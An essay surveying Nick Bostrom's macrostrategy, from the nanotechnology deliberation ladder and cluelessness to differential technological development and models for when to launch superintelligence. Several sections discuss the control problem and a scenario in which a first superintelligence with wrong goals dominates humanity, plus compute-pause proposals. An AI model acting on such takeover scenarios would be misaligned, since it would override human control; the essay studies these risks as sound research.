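# Nick Bostrom's macrostrategy: how present choices shape humanity's long-run future

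## Macrostrategy and crucial considerations: whether to fund nanotechnology

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run future. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at the University of Oxford. One of his examples is whether people who care about that future should want more funding for nanotechnology research. Nanotechnology here means machines that would build products atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. No one has built such machines, and some researchers doubt that anyone could. Bostrom works through the question in seven steps. Each step after the first reverses the previous answer, and he sees no reason to think that the seventh is the last.

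Most of this work happened at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 with enough money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin to employ a few people for three years. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Drexler was an early hire and stayed to the end. Anders Sandberg (2024), a senior researcher there, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the later years. The idea behind it, that one can investigate humanity's long-term prospects with some rigour and learn something useful for decisions, was older. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom now directs research at the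 Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to his *Media resources and contact information* page. *Macrostrategy research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on the field's AI-related questions.

### Existential risk and maxipok

Whether more nanotechnology would be good depends on the goal. Bostrom focuses on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Humanity would also suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived and spread through space but then used everything it had gained for worthless ends.

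Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism, uses chess to explain why anyone needs a single quantity to watch. A chess player cannot calculate every line to checkmate, so they look some moves ahead and score the position by rough signs such as material and king safety. Someone trying to do the most good across billions of years cannot calculate to the end either. Bostrom proposes that they use maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", which is one without existential catastrophe. This means choosing the available act with the lowest P(existential catastrophe | act). He relies so heavily on this one number because a catastrophe would destroy such a large future.

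Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and says it can mislead in two cases. First, some outcomes might be worse than extinction, and someone who feared such a "hell" scenario might accept slightly more existential risk to make it less likely. Second, some actions might slightly improve or worsen the whole course of civilization without causing anything drastic, and maxipok gives those effects no weight.

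How much falls under the exception for small shifts is now disputed. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. He expects a surviving civilization to achieve only a small fraction of what it could, so he concludes in Forethought's *Better Futures* that there is more room to improve the second factor.

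MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turn this thought against maxipok directly. They compare an act *x* with a baseline *b* in which one simply wastes the time or money, and split the gain in expected value into two parts:

(P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future given that people avoid it. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilization 5% worse at all later times. If K_b is 1, the left-hand part is +0.01 and the right-hand part is −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Someone following maxipok would still form the government, because maxipok counts only the left-hand part.

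The example depends on a permanent 5% loss. In a passage MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom argues that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best track over time, so likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. They reply that an immortal dictator might never come to care about morality. They also think that rival groups may divide space among themselves and use their shares well or badly, and that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. These are good reasons to doubt such a sharp division. They are weaker objections to maxipok itself, which Bostrom offered only as a rule of thumb, because one invented case does not refute a rule of thumb. The critics would have to show that some other rule gives better guidance across the choices people actually face.

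### The nanotechnology ladder

A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, not just adjust it. Bostrom imagines a hiker in a forest, with a map and a compass, working out how much water to pour away to travel lighter. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. The calculations about water may still be correct, but they no longer matter. Similarly, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as more funding for nanotechnology, while the final aim stays the same.

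A sequence of crucial considerations about one goal that point in alternating directions is a deliberation ladder. Bostrom warms up with one about voting. A single vote almost never decides an election; but the result affects millions of lives; but if the race is close, the voters' judgement is evidently a poor guide to the candidates. He gets through about ten turns before running out of steam. The nanotechnology ladder is shorter and more serious:

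1. Nanotechnology could have great uses in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Fund it.
2. Armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which would pose an existential risk. Do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. Should responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it instead, and the danger will be greater. Fund it.
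4. The responsible people are already ahead. Extra money would only bring the dangerous moment closer and leave less time to prepare. Do not add any.
5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and hardly anyone will until a massive project is under way and people take the prospect seriously. The earlier such a project starts, the lower the technological base it builds on and the longer it takes, so an early start means more years of serious preparation. Push as hard as possible.
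6. The danger depends on more than preparation. Superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every domain) or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive before nanotechnology and remove or reduce its risks. Nanotechnology would do nothing to reduce theirs. Oppose extra funding.
7. Opposition would make enemies of nanotechnology researchers, and other scientists might take the opponents for anti-science. A small group can hardly move a national budget, but it might persuade friendly scientists to add safeguards. Do not oppose extra funding.

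Bostrom credits *Engines of Creation* with parts of this reasoning, in particular the warning about alienating scientists and the claim that people will not prepare seriously until there is a serious project.

The argument for an early start is the least intuitive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project launched today would take 30 years, while one launched in 20 years, with better technology, would take 15. The early project would finish in year 30 and the late one in year 35. Starting now would bring the danger five years closer but double the period of serious preparation from 15 years to 30. This argument assumes that nobody prepares until the project begins. If people would start preparing today either way, they would have 30 years with the early project and 35 with the late one, so the case against extra funding would apply again.

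The argument about sequence depends on the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless civilization collapses, people will eventually develop all generally useful technologies that are possible. If all of these dangers must come, people can choose only their order. Ubiquitous surveillance is an uncomfortable thing to hope for, though. It resembles the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, in which people accept lasting control in return for a lower chance of extinction. Someone who follows maxipok can accept that trade, but someone who also counts milder permanent losses would first want to know how much would be lost.

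Unlike the other reasons, the risk of alienating scientists bears on whether a small group should campaign against the funding, not on whether faster nanotechnology would be good. Later in the same talk, Bostrom still says that nanotechnology "looks bad" and that he would prefer slower progress. So the ladder, as he leaves it, supports two compatible conclusions: it would be better if nanotechnology came more slowly, and a small group should not sacrifice scientists' goodwill by opposing the funding.

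### Why the ground keeps shifting

Bostrom thinks such ladders are a far bigger problem for anyone trying to benefit the whole future than for someone who wants a healthy family and a decent career. Billions of people have pursued ordinary goals and learned from the results, and evolution has probably fitted human wishes to what people can get. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilization for billions of years. The goal itself is also hard to grasp. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite amounts of good and bad, and then it is unclear how any act could change the total. In *Technological revolutions*, a chapter for a volume on nanotechnology, Bostrom (2007) had already raised the further difficulty that a technological revolution can reshape culture and perhaps human nature along with material conditions.

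His other two explanations concern timing. Humanity may be fairly near a pivotal point in its history, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but too far away to see what to do about it. And people have only recently acquired some of the concepts they need for thinking about such things, so they keep making new discoveries. This last explanation is the encouraging one, because such discoveries should become rarer once people have worked through the new concepts, whereas the lack of experience gives no reason to expect this. Bostrom's examples of unsettled questions include whether insects are sentient. If they are, there are so many of them that a policy's effect on insects might outweigh its effect on people.

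### Whether to trust the current verdict

Each new argument on the ladder reversed the previous verdict, which may give us reason to doubt the latest one. Philosophers call a general form of this worry cluelessness, meaning that we can't say, even in expectation, whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right or wrong. He argued that we have almost no idea what those consequences will be.

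Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answered part of the objection by separating simple from complex cases. The day a couple conceive a child may change who is alive in a thousand years, but there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of conceiving on Tuesday to be better than those of conceiving on Wednesday, so one can treat good and bad surprises as equally likely and let them cancel. In complex cases there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, and the arguments about nanotechnology look much more like this. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, denies that the distinction holds, which would put even the simple cases back in doubt. Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), applied the problem of complex cases to charity. He argued that if the reasonable probabilities for indirect effects cover a wide range,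 and one may choose any option that no rival beats across the whole range, then many of effective altruists' proposed rankings lose their support.

DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Calculating an act's expected value requires a list of its possible outcomes, and most of them have never occurred to anyone in any detail. Intuition cannot make up for this, because evidence about what dominates the long run is weak and people have so often found considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni concludes that no strategy comes out better than another when judged impartially. One reply, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular act and leaving total welfare aside. That may help with keeping a promise or repaying a debt, but it helps less with nanotechnology,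 where the reasons are themselves predictions about what funding would lead to.

Bostrom offered the 2014 audience several remedies, which he called "prima facie plausible" things to try. One is to shrink each update: since new crucial considerations keep turning up, a striking new argument should move one's estimates less than it first seems to. A toy calculation shows how far that goes. Let the visible arguments give some act a value *v*, and let *q* be the probability that an unseen consideration would turn *v* into −*v*. The expected value is then

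(1 − q)v − qv = (1 − 2q)v

If *q* is 0.2, the verdict keeps 60% of its force, and if *q* is 0.5, it keeps none. Any *q* below 0.5 still leaves a reason to act, though a weaker one. DiGiovanni would deny that anyone can justify a precise *q*. If the most one can defend is a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the result runs from +0.4*v* to −0.4*v*, and shrinking the estimate doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative.

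The ladder provides little reassurance about *q*. Anyone who expects the next argument to favour funding, because the last six each reversed the conclusion, should already favour funding. When the number of remaining steps is unknown, this kind of reasoning leads to a probability near one half. We can avoid that result if we deny that unseen considerations usually overturn the visible ones. If they only add to the tally, and are equally likely to fall on either side, they cancel as in Greaves's simple cases and *v* stands. The record is mixed, since the early-start argument reversed an earlier reason but the point about alienating scientists left the preference for slower nanotechnology unchanged. That preference deserves some trust, but much less than the argument for it inspires on first reading.

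More analysis, which is Bostrom's own line of work, is worth the effort if crucial considerations eventually run out or become less important. His slides also allude to quiescence search, a technique in which a chess program keeps calculating through a run of captures until the position is stable. The analogy holds only if deliberation about the far future also reaches stable conclusions. If new arguments keep reversing the verdict, a longer analysis ends with a different verdict that is no better justified.

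The advice to avoid hasty acts, especially irrevocable ones, depends much less on the current verdict, because the freedom to change course is worth having whichever way the next argument points. The advice does assume that people will know more later and use that knowledge well. It also assumes that waiting is reversible. The argument about irresponsible developers is a reason to doubt this, since responsible developers may never regain a lead they lose by waiting.

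The moral parliament deals with a different kind of ignorance, uncertainty about which moral theory is true. A person gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability, imagines them bargaining and compromising, and does what they decide. Someone 60% confident in utilitarianism would give it 60 of 100 seats. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about values, but it doesn't supply missing facts, so the 60 utilitarians still would not know how to vote on nanotechnology. If they were honest about that, the other delegates would in effect decide. Bostrom recommends something close to this for individuals. A person who is partly altruistic and partly egoistic, and whose altruistic conclusions keep changing as new considerations arise, might follow the egoistic part until the altruistic reasoning becomes stable. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, a discussion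 of DiGiovanni's view, includes the similar idea that people can still act on values they never based purely on the impartial good. These approaches give a clueless person something to do, but they require setting aside, at least for a while, the aim of benefiting the whole future.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion keeps that aim. He proposes building up civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, by which he means its propensity to use its powers well more than the powers themselves. A wiser civilization would be better placed to deal with unseen considerations, whichever course they supported. But the belief that wiser deliberation leads to a better far future is itself a forecast, so DiGiovanni's argument applies to it too. Bostrom concedes that a crucial consideration could show this course to be wrong as well, and calls it "a reasonable guess". In the case of nanotechnology, the same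 guess supports staying on good terms with the scientists and working with them on safeguards, a policy that would be easy to reverse if an eighth argument showed it to be wrong.

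## Which technologies should come first

One argument against funding nanotechnology was that superintelligence might arrive first and remove the danger. Bostrom defends that order in the strategy chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the rest of the future depends on machine superintelligence. Humans dominate other animals because their brains are somewhat better, and a machine that far exceeded human abilities might dominate humans in the same way. It could improve itself and invent most other technologies, and the first such machine might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Its goals would then determine the future. The control problem, as Bostrom calls it, is how to make sure that the machine does what its makers intend. Failure could lead to an existential catastrophe, but a machine that did what they intended could protect people from most other dangers,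 including asteroids, pandemics and wars.

### If every technology will arrive

The chapter relies on the technological completion conjecture, as did the argument about nanotechnology. In the book, Bostrom applies it to basic capabilities more than to particular machines, and his only condition is that research does not effectively stop. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the box will fill if the pouring continues.

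Scientists sometimes argue that cutting funds for dangerous research is futile because someone else will do the work. Bostrom points out that they almost never use this argument against increasing their own funds, though it would apply equally well. National self-interest may explain the double standard. Suppose a technology brings its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everyone. A country that expects to suffer the harm whatever it does will at least want the benefit. But even if someone will eventually build a technology, policy can still affect when it arrives, who builds it and what other technologies exist by then.

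Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing the technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. He introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he argued that governments can rarely enforce a ban completely, and that with self-replicating nanomachines "even a single breach could be terminal". Governments have more influence, he argued, over the order in which technologies are developed. He wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many powers had the weapons, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons.

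Bostrom has kept the same principle since 2002 but reversed his conclusion from it about AI. In the 2002 paper he thought early superintelligence was desirable and saw a strong case for pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible". By 2014 he wanted AI and computer hardware to advance more slowly, because he now gave far more weight to preparation.

### State risks, step risks and the order of arrival

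A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or of nuclear war in a world of rival states, accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is *h*, the chance over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. A hypothetical yearly chance of 0.1% comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. People incur a step risk once, during a transition, and making the transition faster does little to reduce it. Someone who runs across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thinks that building superintelligence might be a step risk if the last stage of its development is fast.

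State risks are a reason to hurry, but Bostrom judges today's state risks to be fairly low. He thought a catastrophe within ten years would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it was in 2014, so a decade's delay would add little risk and might allow a lot of preparation for step risks.

Kenzi Amodei questions that judgement in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book. There are at least 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilization that colonized space. Some step between a lifeless star system and a spacefaring civilization must therefore be extremely hard, and this step is called the "Great Filter". If it lies ahead of us, something usually stops civilizations like ours. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, since it would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. That would leave dangers that come before AI, which would be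 a reason to hurry. One participant replied that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough, which makes it more likely that the hard step is in the past. Since nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin, we can infer little about the next few decades from the empty sky.

The argument about order can be put in a line of algebra. Let *s* be the risk of existential catastrophe from building superintelligence and *n* the risk from nanotechnology. Assume that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about *s*. The total risk is then

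superintelligence first: *s*

nanotechnology first: *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*

The second total is larger by *n*(1 − *s*), however large *s* is. If *s* is 20% and *n* is 5%, the totals are 20% and 24%. This is why Bostrom can say that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even though it might be the riskiest technology.

The calculation assumes that *s* is the same at both dates. If developing superintelligence second gives researchers extra years that lower its risk to *s′*, then developing nanotechnology first is safer whenever *n* + (1 − *n*)*s′* is less than *s*. With the same figures, *s′* would have to fall below about 15.8%, a drop of a little over four percentage points. If *s* were 50%, the required drop would be less than three points. If *s* were only 2%, developing nanotechnology first would be riskier however long the delay, because nanotechnology alone would add a 5%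 risk.

Bostrom has two reasons to expect the risk to fall with time. When he wrote, people had only recently recognized the control problem, and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. Wars might also become rarer and public reasoning about risk might improve, though he leaves readers to decide how much improvement to hope for. In a note he adds another argument for developing nanotechnology first, which is that governments might learn to cooperate by facing a lesser danger before a greater one. But nanotechnology might also produce much faster computers, which he thinks would make AI more dangerous. He therefore claims only a prima facie case for developing superintelligence first.

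People could avoid most of this trade-off by slowing both technologies, and slowing nanotechnology more. They would then keep the preferred order and also gain the time.

### Signposts

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom extends this reasoning to a list of signposts, which are measurable quantities that we can say are better to have more or less of. A good signpost must be easy to recognize, and there must be strong reasons to be sure whether more or less of it is better. Everyone wants more "expected value", but it fails the first test because it is hard to tell which actions provide it. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count but fails the second test, since it is unclear whether more would be better. Bostrom sets aside how much influence anyone has over each quantity. The answers on his slides, which he labels "very" tentative, fall into four groups.

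| Answer in 2014 | Quantities |
|---|---|
| More or faster is better | Solutions to the control problem; biological enhancement of human intelligence; peace and international cooperation; the effective altruism movement; the lead of the front-running AI project |
| Less or slower is better | Computer hardware; AI; nanotechnology |
| Probably less or slower | Whole brain emulation; synthetic biology |
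| Unknown | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

The answers on AI and on the control problem both depend on how much researchers will know about control when superintelligence arrives. They can know more by then if they work faster or have more time.

Whether hardware should improve faster is less obvious. Faster computers bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They can also make up for a lack of skill. Bostrom says in the talk that with enough computing power you might build AI "without really knowing much about what you're doing". In the book he adds the problem of a hardware overhang. If chips improve quickly, the first program capable of superintelligence may have far more computing power available than it needs, and its abilities might then grow too fast for anyone to respond. But he also thinks that if other existential risks were very high,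 an earlier superintelligence could be worth its dangers.

As feared, understanding of AI has not kept up with its growth. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts current spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars and uses a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can identify many of the individual concepts that a model represents, but they cannot yet fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers.

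Bostrom was less accurate about who would benefit from better hardware. He expected faster chips to help small projects catch up with large ones, because being able to afford more computers would matter less. But more computing power kept making models better, so the leading projects bought enormous quantities of it. This may also have reduced the overhang, because developers use new chips almost as soon as they can get them. Some overhang remains, though, because those chips would already be available if someone found a much more efficient method of building AI.

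The case for enhancing human intelligence first needs more argument, because cleverer people would also build AI sooner. If enhancement sped up all intellectual work equally, Bostrom argues, the same progress on controlling AI would happen before superintelligence, but in fewer years. He expects the actual effect to be positive, because work on control seems to depend heavily on exceptional reasoning, while AI research can get further by trial and error. More intelligent societies would also be more likely to see why the control problem matters. His argument that enhancement would help is reasonable, but AI has moved much too fast for the method he discusses most, genetic selection of embryos, to matter soon. It would take decades to produce a single adult researcher that way.

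Bostrom takes no position on whether faster economic growth is good or bad on balance. Growth funds schools and may make cooperation easier, but it also funds AI research. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that faster growth is bad on balance, since many people working in parallel can speed up AI, while the control problem needs long chains of sequential thought. Others think faster growth is good on balance. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is slightly faster AI, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. People can't make everyday office decisions on that basis, which is a good reason to keep the question of whether an effect is good or bad separate from advice about what to do.

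### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Some people hope it would be a safer route to superintelligence than AI, since an emulation might have human motives and familiar abilities. Bostrom is only partly persuaded, because our experience with ordinary minds might not tell us what an enhanced copy would do, and people can be cruel and selfish even without the power a superintelligence might have.

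If emulation came first, humanity would also have to survive two dangerous transitions, because AI is ultimately the more powerful technology and would still follow. Suppose that emulation carries a 10% risk and that AI without emulation carries 20%. Emulations would then have to cut the later AI risk to about 11% to keep the total risk at 20%. They might be able to do this. In Bostrom's example, emulations running at 100,000 times the speed of a brain could do 50,000 years of thinking about the control problem during a six-month lead over their rivals.

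Bostrom's strongest reason against funding whole brain emulation is what he calls a technology coupling, in which work on one technology tends to produce another. Engineers might learn enough from the research to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design, long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Such a system would lack human motives by default, and its makers might not understand why it worked, so research meant to reach the best outcome could lead to the worst.

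Twelve years later, emulation is still far off. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fruit fly whose 139,255 model neurons make a virtual body walk and groom, but it cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation worldwide. In their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), they identify a shortage of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every cell in an animal's brain. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, capture only half of them, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

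If work on small brains succeeds, Schons optimistically expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The first human emulation would probably be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. Larger projects are starting anyway. Stanford researchers plan to collect five years of data and use it to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible or useful.

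Bostrom thought that promoting emulation would be most attractive if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, which they no longer are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. A human emulation would then take roughly another year, even with the help of superintelligent AI, because technicians would still have to physically slice, stain and image the tissue. The memo also estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If these estimates are roughly right, the worry about neuromorphic AI is no longer a strong reason to oppose emulation research, but there is also little reason now to fund it as a safer route to superintelligence.

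Bostrom distrusted neuromorphic AI because engineers can imitate something without understanding it. The same danger has arisen with today's language models, which developers train largely by having them imitate human writing and whose workings they cannot fully explain.

### Can anyone choose the order?

The completion conjecture may make technologies look more inevitable than they are. Paper lanterns rose on hot air before the year 200, but no one flew in a balloon until 1783. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed human clone. Bostrom can reply that the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. In *Existential Risks* he also tied the difficulty of bans to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. These replies are fair, but they make the conjecture less useful. If people can hold a technology back for centuries, its eventual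 arrival is a poor reason to face it soon. And a world government that permanently banned one technology while allowing other research would disprove the conjecture. The conjecture works better as a forecast about competing states and companies, and that forecast is hard to dismiss for AI because AI is so profitable.

Another objection is that technologies are too entangled for anyone to speed up only the safe ones. A tool that reveals why a model makes mistakes can help people make it safer or more powerful. This is a serious problem, but whether a project is worth doing often depends on how much sooner it brings superintelligence, which is hard to estimate. Suppose that safety researchers make one unit of progress a year. A project that adds half a unit and brings superintelligence forward by three months is still worth doing, because researchers lose only a quarter of a unit. If it brings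 superintelligence forward by nine months, they lose three quarters of a unit, and the project does more harm than good.

The gradual arrival of AI creates more trouble for Bostrom's analysis. He treated superintelligence as a possible step risk because he assumed a fast final stage, and he expected experience to contribute little to control because nobody can rehearse an intelligence explosion. Instead, companies have released a series of increasingly capable systems that researchers can study, which makes extra years more valuable than he assumed. Gradual arrival also creates a new state risk, since each year that many people have powerful, poorly understood AI adds to the chance of accidents and misuse. Bostrom's estimate that a decade's delay would do little harm applied to the technology of 2014, and it is harder to defend now. He could still be right about the final stage, because progress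 could become very fast once AI systems do most of the research.

Later versions of differential development rely less on the claim that every possible technology will eventually be developed. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink, Bostrom's former colleague Anders Sandberg and others proposed "differential technology development" as a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and less risky substitutes for it. Their main precedent is clean energy, where governments paid for substitutes while fossil fuels were still in use. A funder can apply the principle without accepting that every possible technology will arrive, and even after a harmful one has begun to spread.

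Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023, short for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence, such as better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, without giving a central authority the power to decide what everyone else may build. In 2002 Bostrom was willing to count an advance as beneficial even if it helped attack and defence equally, provided that "responsible" countries made it, which leaves open who decides which countries are responsible. Buterin avoids that question, but he mostly gives up the other half of Bostrom's principle, which is to slow down dangerous technologies. Better vaccines and safer software would help against many misuses of AI but much less against a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

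Buterin seems to have noticed this gap. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips might need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover either every chip or none, so that no one could use it against a single rival. Those bodies would still hold much of the central power he had hoped to avoid.

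## When to launch superintelligence

Buterin's proposed pause would last a year or two. Whether that is too short or too long depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now count, while an impersonal view also includes people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom has worked out how much would be lost by delaying on each view, in papers 23 years apart, and reached very different answers.

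### What delay costs future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom noted that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars and supposed that each could support 10^10 people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses roughly 10^14 potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

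Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Much of the case for maxipok rests on this comparison.

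The philosopher David Thorstad disputes such figures in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Thorstad objects that this assumes people can now lower the risk over the whole future, when civilization would also have to survive every later century. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, civilization would need an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten years. Bostrom has a reason to expect the risk to fall, since a superintelligence that worked as intended might remove most other dangers. But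 the astronomical figures hold only if it permanently removes nearly all of them.

### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Critics often compare it instead to Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

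He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, then launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

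Never launching is a weak alternative, though, because people could also wait until a launch was safer. Let m0 = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 = 1/1400 the rate afterwards. Let p0 be the risk of extinction from launching today, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

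The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and the wait until risk falls that far:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the bracket is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

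Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. The first year of waiting removes about five percentage points of AI risk but adds a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and after about 9.4 years they no longer make up for the deaths. The launch then goes ahead with a 19% risk of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch at once.

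Launching early is better if safety research is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting is pointless if research progresses at 1% a year, while at 50% a year most of the safety work is done in just under four years.

The best wait hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years, which has attracted the most publicity. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) reported Bostrom's caution that the estimate is hypothetical. It assumes that medicine can eliminate deaths from ageing, for which there is no clinical evidence. If the true figure were 1,200 years, the best wait in the example would grow by about two weeks. It would change more if superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, in which case the best wait would be about 19.5 years.

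### The same choice for civilization

Neither of Bostrom's papers applies the same example to the survival of civilization, but the calculation is short. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction, and assume that a successful superintelligence removes that danger. The chance that civilization survives is

e^(−h·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

and it is highest if people launch when AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). With h at 0.1% and the same safety progress as before, that level is about 0.9%, which AI risk reaches after about 38 years.

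| Launch | AI risk at launch | Expected remaining life of people alive today | Chance that civilization survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

This has the same form as a model Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites. Binder weighs the state risk of waiting against the step risk of launching, and finds that people should launch once the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success no longer exceeds the yearly background risk. Bostrom's formula is almost the same, but the risk of waiting is a person's own death, at 2.5% a year, instead of the end of civilization, at 0.1%. This 25-fold difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between 9 years and 38.

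An impersonal view therefore doesn't always favour a long wait. Someone who put the other dangers at 1% a year would launch after about 17 years. Thorstad's objection would lengthen this wait. If superintelligence removed only half of those dangers, civilization would gain less from launching, and the best wait would be about 44 years.

### Whose death rate

The death rate of 2.5% needs more scrutiny than the 1,400 years. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die old. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion, so the model makes the early years of a delay look about three times as deadly as they are. With a rate of 1%, which allows for today's population growing older during the delay, the best delay in the example rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and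 the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%. A delay of about 17 years is still less than half of what would be best for civilization.

Individuals differ far more in when they would want a launch. A healthy 20-year-old already has a death rate as low as the one superintelligence is assumed to bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until they begin to age. If their yearly chance of dying reached 0.3% at 50, they would do best to wait about 30 years, even if they cared only about themselves. An 80-year-old would want a launch within a few years.

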